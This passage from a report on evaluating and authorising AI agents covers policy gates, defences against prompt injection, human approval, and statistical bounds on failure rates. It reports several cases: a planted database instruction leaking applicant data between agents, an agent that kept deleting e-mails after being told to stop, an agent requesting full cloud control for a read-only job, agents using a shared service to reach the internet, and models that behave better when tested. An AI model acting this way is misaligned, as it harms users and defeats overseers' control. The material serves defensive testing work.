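In a separate set of medical tasks, where simulated users tried to manipulate the agent, 62% of runs broke a rule. On the ordinary tasks, the violation rate rose from 23% to 39% when the medical agent wrote its own web requests instead of choosing from eight specific tools.

With the checks on, recorded violations fell to zero, but the same code blocks violations and counts them, so the zero is not independent evidence that the checks work. If a programmer had misunderstood a rule, the check would have let violations through and the count would still have been zero. Only forced calls written by someone who didn't write the checks could reveal such a mistake.

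The rise in completed tasks is more surprising, since people often expect limits to hinder an agent. Hong and colleagues suggest this happens because a blocked call returns an error explaining the rule, and the agent then finds a permitted way to do the job. The gains for the airline agent may be due to chance, but those for the other two agents probably aren't. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are old models, and current ones would probably break fewer rules.

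The rules that were hard to write as code concerned tone, invented facts, the order of a conversation, and judgements such as whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation. A developer can replace a judgement with a cruder check, such as blocking compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but this would also block it for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

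### A gate can block the right action

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) examines agents whose tools don't enforce policy. In the airline benchmark, the cancellation tool confirms that a booking exists and then cancels it, even if the airline's policy forbids this. The tool returns no error, and the agent may report success. With GPT-4o mini, a small older model, 78% of failed runs left the database wrong without any tool raising an error.

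Four gates, small programs that read the proposed call and the database, rejected forbidden changes. They covered cancellations, baggage, passenger numbers, and changes to records that the agent hadn't read. Across 250 runs, the gates raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 750 new runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The estimated chance of completing a task five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%. With the newer GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody has repeated that test, and the true gain could be anywhere from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

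In one task, a customer lied about the facts to get a cancellation. The agent handled this correctly in all 16 runs with the gates, and in at most one of 16 without them. Repeating the rule in the prompt would probably not have helped, because the model was wrong about the facts, which the gate looked up.

The gates varied widely in accuracy. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, but only two correctly; the other 40 were changes that the task required. When the researchers removed gates one at a time from a five-gate version, the success rate rose with every removal except that of the cancellation gate.

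This audit covered only the calls that the gates blocked, so it can't show whether they let forbidden calls through, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to grant access. The gates also fail open, meaning that if one crashes, the call goes ahead. Reddy and colleagues chose this to avoid extra false alarms, which is reasonable in a benchmark. For a class 3 or 4 action, the gate should fail closed, and testers can check this by crashing it.

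In a retail version of the benchmark, where the tools already enforced many of the rules, extra gates brought no benefit. Building a rule into the tool is usually better than adding a gate. Much of the evidence in both studies comes from the same airline benchmark, so together they provide less support than two independent studies would.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

A gate works when a call is visibly wrong, but prompt injection can produce a call that looks ordinary, such as sending an e-mail, and is wrong only because an attacker's text caused it. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, addresses this by controlling what each of its two models can read. *CaMeLoT* (2026) traces this two-model design to a pattern Willison proposed in 2023.

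A *privileged* model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program for the whole task. A *quarantined* model reads the e-mails and web pages but can't call tools, so it can only return values, such as a client's name. An instruction hidden in an e-mail never reaches the privileged model, which chooses the actions. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. It can use that record to refuse a tool call, for instance when private data would go to someone with no right to read it.

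Agents complete fewer tasks under CaMeL because the privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on multi-step industrial tasks and found that CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reduction averaged 13.4 points.

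They also found that data can leak when several CaMeL agents work together, even if each agent keeps its own guarantee. In their demonstration, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contains a planted instruction to e-mail the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both treat the planted text as data. But the coordinator pastes the summary into its request to a notification agent, which treats the whole request as trusted instructions and sends the e-mail.

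Their repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter refuses any request that mixes them. They measured how often planted instructions succeeded, using 949 attacked tasks for each model and design:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
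| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

On the industrial tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the two strongest models. For GPT-5.5, the design reduced the number of completed tasks without stopping any attack that would otherwise have succeeded. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because in a large study, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model tested. Whether the protection is worth the lost tasks depends on the consequence class. A company might accept losing one task in seven to keep customer records from leaking, but probably not to protect an agent that sorts internal tickets.

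Those tests ran without CaMeL's policies on where data may go. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching the policies on halves the number of banking tasks that CaMeL completes. It also reports that CaMeL's tracking can leak secrets. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only on the branch of the program that runs, so a skipped step can reveal, for example, whether a balance exceeds some amount.

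LLMbda comes with computer-checked proofs that its tracking is sound. An agent built on it completed about as many banking tasks with enforcement on as CaMeL did without its policies. Attacks still succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, since the proofs cover only the property they state. CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time, while *CaMeLoT* can express requirements on a whole task, such as a rule that an agent must eventually unfreeze any account it freezes.

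Forced-failure tests suit these designs well. A tester can replace the quarantined model's output with an attacker's text and check whether that text appears in the instructions of any model that plans actions. Repeating this test at every boundary between agents would have exposed the leak of the applicants' data, whether or not the notification agent acted on the text.

### What a person's approval is worth

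In an approval gate, software holds an action until a person judges it. Organisations can test the software like any other control, but the person's judgement is harder to test, and many assume that it works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its finished output, so oversight has to happen while the agent is working. Approval requests do arrive during the work, but they help only if the person reads them.

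Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an earlier figure of 93%. High approval rates don't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. It would be more useful to measure how often users approve harmful requests.

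Anthropic also tested human approval. The website Hyrax reports that human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a model that judges each command automatically, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate didn't fall. Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default on several plans, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers' decline within a session is harder to dismiss because it compares human results only with other human results. Like human approval, the classifier isn't an enforced control, because it relies on a model's judgment, and it missed 116 of the dangerous commands.

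Many users also turn off approval requests, leaving no human approval to evaluate in those sessions. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users give it more freedom.

People may make better approval decisions when they are asked about fewer, larger things. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, though their reasons may be unrelated to safety. An experiment by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, suggests that fewer requests alone don't help. The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

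| Design | Average requests per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model passes some actions and refers the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets standing rules: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who set their own rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that the assistant asked about. Some of these approvals were sensible, such as letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. But 59% of the rule-setters who were asked also let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, compared with 35% of the participants who had to approve every action. That second group spent about eight seconds on each action. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

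A reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that they have caught an agent's errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced silent defects, and those who missed a defect were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the fault, and others misread evidence of it. A better display may not fix this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), reviewers using an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

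*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Srivastava gives human oversight credit only if somebody has measured it using planted errors at a realistic workload. If the consequences are severe or irreversible, someone outside the team that runs the system must do the measuring.

Suppose a manager reviews 40 payments a day for the supplier agent. Over four working weeks, an independent tester could mix 20 harmful requests into the 800 real ones and stop any that the manager approves from being paid. Some should carry a misleading description, such as "$900 to the usual supplier" on a call that pays $9,000 to a new account. The tester would record how many harmful requests the manager caught, how long each decision took, how many good payments the manager refused, and whether the manager caught fewer harmful requests late in the day.

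Even this test may overstate how often the manager would catch a harmful request. One request in 41 is harmful in the test, but in real use it might be one in 10,000, and people check more carefully when they sometimes find something.

The reviewer also needs the power to stop the action. Srivastava treats a claim of human oversight as refuted if the reviewer can't block or reverse what the agent does. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting e-mails from her real inbox without confirming, and continued when she told it to stop. Her instruction to confirm was part of the prompt, and no software held the deletions until she answered. A tester can check for this problem by having the reviewer refuse a request and seeing whether the action happens anyway.

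### Why two failure rates can't simply be multiplied

Suppose a company tests two safeguards and finds that a payment check misses 10% of harmful payments and the manager misses 20%. Multiplying these rates to conclude that both miss 2% assumes the misses are independent, as with the paired controls for class 4. Without that assumption, the share that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

Out of 1,000 harmful payments, the check misses 100 and the manager misses 200. These totals don't show how many payments are in both groups. If the manager catches all 100 that the check missed, nothing gets through. If the manager misses all 100, they all get through. As a formula, the limits are:

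max(0, 0.1 + 0.2 − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(0.1, 0.2)

If an automatic check misses 10% of harmful payments and a manager misses 20%, multiplying these rates gives an estimate that 2% get past both. That is correct only if the manager is as likely to miss a harmful payment that passed the check as one the check caught. The true figure is likely to be higher, because a harmful payment that passes the check probably looks ordinary and so is more likely to fool a person too. A manager who knows about the check may also relax. If the manager misses 70% of the harmful payments that the check missed, 7% get through, which is three and a half times the estimate.

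Anthropic's figures show that a second safeguard might add little. The classifier missed 11.0% of dangerous commands and the human testers missed 86.4%. If their misses were independent, using both would lower the failure rate from 11.0% to 9.5%. The true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 11.0%, because the testers' 143 catches could have included all 116 commands that the classifier missed, or none of them. Anyone with the raw results could find the true rate by counting the commands that both missed.

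The best way to test a pair of safeguards is to send the same harmful calls through both, in their normal order, and count those that get past both. The tester should then break whatever the two share, such as a login service, a supplier list or a cloud account, and send the calls again. OpenAI's Artifactory was a shared part of this kind. Agents used it to exchange messages when they should have been working separately, and to reach the internet. Until someone runs this test, the company should assume that the payment check and the manager together miss 10% of harmful payments, the same as the check alone.

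## How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose an engineer sends 20 forbidden payments to the payment server, and the server refuses them all. Twenty is still a small number of trials. A server that let through one forbidden payment in ten on average would refuse 20 in a row about 12% of the time.

A simple formula gives the strongest claim that a given number of clean trials can support. People misuse it mainly by counting trials that don't meet its assumptions.

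### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails in a share p of trials, and the result of one trial has no effect on the next. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is:

P(no failure in n trials) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The zero-failure bound at 95% confidence is the failure rate at which this chance has dropped to 5%. For any confidence c:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − c

p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

After 20 clean trials, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139, so the payment server might still let through 13.9% of forbidden payments. Solving for n instead gives the number of clean trials that a claim needs:

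| Claim: the system fails less often than | Clean trials at 95% confidence | Clean trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The 95% describes the test. A system that fails exactly 1% of the time would pass all 299 trials only about 5% of the time. The probability that a system with 299 clean trials fails less than 1% of the time also depends on what the company knew about the system beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

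The rule of three puts the 95% bound at about 3 ÷ n after n clean trials. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. The rule is cautious because it slightly overestimates the bound after 299 trials (1.003%, compared with the exact 0.997%) and overestimates it more after ten (30%, compared with 25.9%).

Published bounds on a failure rate can differ because some come from two-sided intervals, which give both the lowest and the highest plausible rate. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper end equals a one-sided bound at 97.5% confidence. After 25 clean trials, the one-sided 95% bound is 11.3% and the upper end of the two-sided interval is 13.7%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, uses both conventions for 20 clean trials, with upper bounds of 13.9% (one-sided) and 16.8% (two-sided). The one-sided bound suits a company that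 only wants to know how high a system's failure rate could be.

If a trial fails, the same claim needs more trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which concerns systems trained by trial and error, calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. The team has to choose one of these plans before it starts. If it stops at 45 trials when none has failed but continues to 77 when one has, a system that fails 5% of the time will pass in 14.5% of cases instead of 10%, because it gets a second chance to pass. If the team repairs the agent after a failure, the result is a new configured system, and the team must start counting again.

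Teams that want to check results during testing need a different calculation. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a bound on the chance of meeting a failure that testing hasn't yet revealed. The bound remains valid however often testers check it, so they can stop as soon as it drops below a limit they chose beforehand.

### From a yearly loss to a number of trials

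The agent that pays suppliers makes, let us say, 10,000 payments a year. Its server refuses anything above $10,000 without a manager's approval, but below that limit the agent decides whether an invoice is genuine. The company can bear a loss of $10,000 a year from wrong payments, which is one payment of the largest size:

10,000 payments a year × P(wrong payment) = 1 wrong payment a year

P(wrong payment) = 1 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0001

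From the table, that takes 29,956 clean trials, or three years' worth of payments. By the rule of three, a company needs about three periods of clean trials to show that something happens less than once per period. If the board would accept a ruinous payment only once in 1,000 years, the company would need 3,000 years' worth, or 30 million trials.

The company can run trials faster than real invoices arrive, but someone has to check the results. Checking 29,956 payments at two minutes each would take about 1,000 hours.

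Even with this record, the company couldn't count on a year without a wrong payment. At a rate of exactly 0.0001, the chance of at least one in a year is 63%. If the board wanted a 95% chance of a year with none, the rate would have to be about 0.000005 or lower, and the company would need about 584,000 clean trials to show it. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) gives another example of how small rates add up. At a 0.5% failure rate per action, 1,000 unattended actions produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

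### Promotion after clean approvals

Many companies would like an agent to stop asking for permission once people have approved its actions often enough. Taneja and Weber, who develop software that holds an agent's commands for approval, criticise the common rule of ten clean approvals because it doesn't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%. The chance that the eleventh action will fail is lower, at 1 in 12 (8.3%) for someone who began with no view about the rate, but ten trials are still too few to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time.

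One proposal is that each organisation choose a tolerable failure rate for each kind of action and use it to calculate how many consecutive approvals are needed. Any rejection resets the count to zero.

| Kind of action | Tolerable failure rate | Clean approvals needed in a row | Average approvals to get there, at exactly that failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, documentation, tests | 10% | 29 | 202 |
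| Shell commands | 5% | 59 | 392 |
| Business logic, dependencies, merges | 2% | 149 | 965 |
| A stricter limit, for illustration | 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 |
| Deployments, credential access, destructive commands | None | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The last column also shows a weakness in the reset rule. An agent that fails 10% of the time will still earn promotion after 202 approvals on average, if the company lets it keep trying. The 5% chance of error applies only to one planned run of 29 trials, not to any 29 clean trials in a row within a longer history. A company could avoid this problem by fixing the total number of trials in advance and counting every failure among them.

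A count of clean trials is also only as reliable as the reviewers who approve them. In Anthropic's experiment, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, an agent that made a dangerous request 10% of the time would have a 67% chance of getting 29 approvals in a row, compared with 5% if reviewers caught every dangerous request.

Careful reviewers can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. Taneja and Weber point out that supervised trials measure how often the agent and its reviewer fail together, and promotion then removes the reviewer. They know of no way to calculate the agent's unsupervised failure rate from the approval record alone. It would be better to let the agent finish a set of tasks on a test copy with nobody intervening, and have people grade the results afterwards.

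Keeping separate counts also makes it more likely that some combination of action and resource passes by luck. If a company tracks 100 combinations, each with a failure rate right at its limit, about five will pass a single test at 95% confidence. To keep the chance of any wrong promotion below 5%, the company could divide the allowed error for each test by 100, from 5% to 0.05%. An action with a 10% limit would then need 73 clean approvals instead of 29.

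### When clean trials count for less

The formula assumes independent trials, but agent tests often aren't independent. Suppose a team writes 30 tasks and runs each 100 times without a failure. Those 3,000 clean runs would be enough to show a failure rate below 0.001 if they were independent. But if the agent fails every time on some kinds of task, the team has sampled only 30 tasks, and those kinds could make up as much as 9.5% of all tasks.

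Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty in a measured success rate:

variance = (variation between tasks + variation between runs of a task ÷ runs per task) ÷ number of tasks

Extra runs shrink only the second term in the brackets. To shrink the first term's contribution, the team has to write more tasks. This helps only if the tasks resemble real use, since more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix. At PocketOS, 10,000 clean runs in a staging environment with no stray token would not have shown what the agent would do when it found one.

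Shared causes are harder to see than repeated prompts. All the trials might use the same test data, tool version or faulty checker. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite work showing that even small departures from independence can change a reliability estimate significantly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that a long clean run may have more pessimistic explanations than a low failure rate, and that assessors need other evidence to rule these out. For AI agents, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, list calculating bounds from dependent records as an open problem.

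Attackers can defeat the calculation completely. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker who can alter what an agent reads, does nothing during testing, and starts once the company has approved the agent. Until then, the results are identical to those of an agent nobody is attacking, so no test can tell the two apart. If nobody checks the agent after approval, the attacker can cause on average at least this many extra harmful events:

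extra events = unchecked actions × (event rate under attack − normal event rate) × chance that a clean system passes the test

For example, suppose a system takes 1,000 unchecked actions, with a 50% event rate under attack and no events otherwise, and the test passes 95% of clean systems. The attacker can then cause an average of 475 events. A stricter test makes no difference if clean systems still pass it 95% of the time.

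Singh tried this on simulated banking tasks with an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now old model. Attacks that began after approval added 1.98 security violations per four tasks. Monitoring that could permanently withdraw the approval worked much better than a stricter test. Against an attacker who could see the monitor's rule and current score, monitoring reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, though partly by stopping the agent from doing some of the tasks.

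A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them would produce the same misleading record even without an attacker. More trials don't help, because the model may recognise those too. Making the tests harder to distinguish from real work should help, but nobody can be sure it has worked. Forced-failure tests of an enforced control avoid the problem because no model takes part in them.

### Tasks with several steps

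A bound on the failure rate of one step doesn't apply to a whole task. If each of 20 steps independently fails 0.5% of the time, about 9.5% of tasks will contain at least one failure.

The calculation is less obvious when a company hopes its agent can't complete the steps. To steal money, for example, an agent might have to find a key, log in to the payment server, raise its own limit and send a payment. Evaluators sometimes test each step separately, from a prepared starting point, and a clean record then means the agent never completed any of them.

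*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what such a record proves about repeated attempts. In its example, an agent fails ten attempts at each of four steps. An agent with an 8.8% chance of success at every step would have only a 2.5% chance of failing all 40 attempts. It would get through all four steps in a row about once in 16,600 tries.

The number of attempts the record covers depends heavily on what happens after a failure, where an attempt is one try at one step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports the claim that the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for 169 attempts, or 185 by a more exact computer calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports that claim for only ten attempts, because the agent no longer needs four successes in a row.

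Companies can use this when they design an agent's environment. If, after each failed attempt, software wipes the workspace and cancels any key the agent has found, the same test record covers about 17 times as many attempts.

These figures depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, that the agent's chance of success at each step is never higher in real use than in the test. Their calculation doesn't test this assumption, which could be wrong if the agent learns from earlier attempts or if one leaked password makes all four steps easy at once. The calculation also excludes any other route to the money. They apply it to a record that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024, in which Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra failed all ten attempts at each of four steps. They note that, according to other researchers, such step-by-step tests can underestimate how often a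 model completes the whole task.

### Why testing can't establish extreme reliability

Engineers faced these limits with flight software long before AI agents. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years.

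Finding and fixing bugs doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli projected that the developers of one experimental program would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Butler and Finelli found one exception. A system that receives one input a day, but can process a test input in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.32 years of testing for the same target. This exception applies to some enforced controls on agents, since engineers can send forbidden calls much faster than real ones arrive. But the inputs have to differ in ways that matter, because 1,000 copies of one request are closer to a single trial. Butler and Finelli also warn that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

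Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a failure-free period:

P(no failure for a further time t) = clean time so far ÷ (clean time so far + t)

If an agent has worked for six months without a serious failure, this formula gives even odds that it will work another six months without one. An observer would have to see a billion hours without a serious failure before the formula gave even odds of a billion more.

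Other evidence helps less than people tend to hope. If a development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten, similar reasoning gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next will be sufficiently reliable. Littlewood and Strigini think this is probably optimistic, because the new system may differ from the old ones in some important way. They accept that a good development record and a long clean test together are better evidence than either alone, but not dramatically better.

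In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that their message still held, but objected to readers who had taken it to imply a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove. The limit depends on the system and the budget. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, which shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment was trustworthy. If there is a one in 20 chance that a checker would report success whatever the agent did, its clean results can't rule that out.

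*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, while another part acknowledges that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### How far prior evidence helps

Later researchers have tried to make better use of what engineers know before testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief that the evidence supports, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 0.00001". The method then finds the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement and calculates what the test results show under it.

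Suppose the assessor wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.001. The least favourable possibility is that, if the system isn't as good as hoped, its rate lies just above 0.001, where it is hardest to tell from a good system. After n clean trials:

odds that the claim is true = odds before testing × (0.99999 ÷ 0.999)ⁿ

An assessor who starts out 80% confident in the claim has odds of 4 to 1. Reaching the required 19 to 1, or 95%, takes 1,574 clean trials, compared with 2,995 under the ordinary formula. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 2,973, so the prior evidence reduces the number by only 22. One who starts at 20% needs 4,373, which is more than the ordinary formula requires.

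In a self-driving car example from *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), prior evidence reduces the required failure-free distance from 275 million miles to 69 million. That is still a lot of driving, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice.

The prior confidence also needs to be justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. For an agent, that favours an access token with narrow permissions or a short program that checks payments. Strong prior confidence in a new model's judgement would be much harder to justify, because its developers can't inspect it in the same way.

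Incomplete records can undo some of the benefit. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that logs which record a failure but not its type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. For example, if a payment check logs only "error", an assessor can't tell whether it refused a good payment or let a bad one through.

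### When to reduce access instead of adding trials

More trials are worthwhile when failures do little damage and can be reversed, the agent does the task often, and software can check the results. A company can reasonably run 299 trials of an agent that labels support tickets. The payment agent would need 29,956 trials, so changing what it can do makes more sense.

If the company lowers the server's limit from $10,000 to $500, it would take 20 wrong payments to lose $10,000 in a year, instead of one. With the agent still making 10,000 payments a year, the tolerable rate rises to 20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.002, and the company needs 1,497 clean trials. Managers would have to approve the larger payments themselves, but the company would run about 28,000 fewer trials.

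Another option is to keep the $10,000 limit and add a check outside the model. A wrong payment then goes through only if the agent makes a mistake and the check misses it:

P(wrong payment goes through) = P(agent makes a mistake) × P(check misses it, given the mistake)

If each probability is below 0.01, the product is below 0.0001. Since either bound could be wrong, the company should show each at 97.5% confidence to have 95% overall. That takes 368 clean trials of the agent and 368 of the check, or 736 in all. This smaller number of trials is enough only if the forced mistakes resemble those the agent actually makes. If its usual mistake is to pay a genuine supplier twice, a check on bank details will miss it every time, and 368 tests with altered bank details won't reveal the problem.

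For some kinds of access, no feasible number of trials is enough. Taneja and Weber never let an agent run destructive commands unattended, however long its clean record, because the record doesn't make those commands reversible. The same policy suits any class 4 access where only the model's judgement prevents the harm.

At PocketOS, even 30,000 clean coding tasks would not have ruled out a deletion rate as high as 1 in 10,000. Testing whether a token with narrower permissions could delete a volume would have taken one attempt on a test volume.

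## Authorising an agent, widening its access and withdrawing it

An authorisation needs limits and an end date as well as test results, because a token that can't delete a volume today may be able to next month if somebody edits its permissions. Srivastava uses the example of an agent that answers customers' questions and issues refunds to show how to get from tests to such a decision. The agent, its tests and its results are invented, so they illustrate the method but don't show that it works.

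### The refund agent's tests

The agent reads policy documents and customer records, and can start a refund up to a fixed limit once a person has approved it. Because showing one customer another's account can't be undone, Srivastava's stricter rules apply. Before testing, the team writes down four claims:

- text in a retrieved note cannot override the refund policy
- a check on the server rejects refunds above the limit, whatever the model outputs, and fails at most 10% of the time
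- no unauthorised refund is ever completed
- the agent shows account data only to the customer it belongs to, and fails at most 10% of the time

Testers plant instructions in 20 notes that the agent retrieves, and three of the notes lead it to request a refund above the limit. The claim about notes allows no exceptions, so these three requests refute it.

The team then tries to force 25 over-limit refunds through a test copy of the payment gateway, and none completes. But based on the two-sided 95% interval, up to 13.7% of such refunds might still get through, which is above the 10% threshold. Another 11 attempts with no completed refund would have brought the upper bound below 10%. Nobody has yet tested how quickly staff would notice a completed refund. The claim about the server remains unresolved, and the agent stays in a sandbox.

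The company adds a separate authorisation service on the server, and a reviewer from outside the building team repeats the tests. Planted notes still lead the agent to request over-limit refunds, but none of 60 forced attempts completes. The two-sided upper bound on the completion rate is now 0.060, which supports the claim for this version of the system. None of 60 attempts to see another customer's account succeeds. Staff step in on time in all ten monitoring drills, though with so few drills the lower bound on their success rate is only 69%.

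### Why the agent gets only a pilot

Srivastava allows five decisions:

- **Deploy:** run the agent within its stated limits
- **Restrict:** run it only under tighter conditions while evidence is incomplete
- **Escalate:** pass the decision to somebody with more authority
- **Remediate:** fix a known fault and retest before extending use
- **Stop:** suspend or retire the agent

The refund agent gets a restricted 30-day pilot on 5% of tickets, with a person still approving refunds. Srivastava rules out full deployment because the ban on unauthorised refunds is absolute and nobody has evidence from realistic operation about whether the agent obeys it. By the same rule, the refuted claim about notes should block deployment, since the notes still influence the model.

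The test results are another reason for caution. Three of 20 planted notes triggered an over-limit request, which gives an upper bound of 37.9%. At that rate, if 6.0% of those requests got past the server, about 2.3% of planted notes might produce a refund. Human approval may catch some of these. Srivastava set the 10% threshold for a pilot with human approval, and says a general release would need a far lower one.

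Limiting the pilot to 5% of tickets reduces how many people a failure can reach, but doesn't prevent the failure. Suppose the company receives 1,000 tickets a day and the agent would leak a record in 1% of them. Over 30 days, the limit cuts the number of leaks from 300 to 15, but the harm to each affected customer is the same. An attacker can also keep opening tickets until one reaches the agent, which would take 20 tickets on average. The safeguards are the authorisation service and a server check that restricts each query to the logged-in customer. Under Srivastava's rules, the pilot could not go ahead without tested controls like these.

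The pilot will handle 1,500 tickets. If none leads to an unauthorised refund, the rate for similar tickets is probably below 0.2%. But if no attacker writes in during those 30 days, the result is little evidence of how the agent handles attacks. The company should therefore plant some test notes in the pilot's tickets.

### Changing what the agent can do

The table shows how the consequence classes and minimum evidence proposed earlier apply to four changes the company might make to the agent's access.

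| New access | Class | New evidence needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 3, because a leaked record can't be recalled | The refund service rejects the agent's new credential; attempts to send a record out by every other route fail | Restrict until the leak test meets a stricter threshold, then deploy |
| Refund limit raised from $100 to $1,000 | 2 for money, 3 for records | Forced refunds just above and just below the new limit; attempts to split a large refund; planted errors for the approver | Keep the old limit until the new tests pass |
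| Open transfers from the main account | 4 | Two separate barriers, each tested by outsiders with the other switched off; a safety case | Escalate, and refuse if only the model judges who gets paid |
| Administrator credential | 4 | Proof that the agent cannot alter its own controls, logs or backups, which the credential makes nearly impossible | Refuse, and offer a narrower credential |

Read-only access removes the refund risk but not the risk of disclosure, the most serious harm the agent could cause. For a general release, the company might want to show that the check on customer records fails less than 1% of the time. With the same two-sided interval, that takes 368 attempts without a failure, so the existing 60 are not enough.

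A higher refund limit needs more evidence because each mistake costs more. If the company makes 1,000 refunds a month and can afford to lose $1,000 a month to wrong ones, it can tolerate ten wrong refunds of $100 but only one of $1,000. The tolerable error rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the number of trials the agent must complete without error rises from 299 to 2,995. The approver's record with small refunds also may not hold for large ones.

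Open transfers make most of the refund evidence irrelevant, because the money no longer has to go to a known customer.

An administrator credential is even worse, because it undermines the controls themselves. Taneja and Weber's product checks an agent's commands before they run, but they admit that an agent that can run shell commands on the same machine could edit the settings that install the check. Agents also sometimes request more access than a job needs. Anthropic reports that when an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account, and a classifier caught the mismatch.

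### When evidence stops counting

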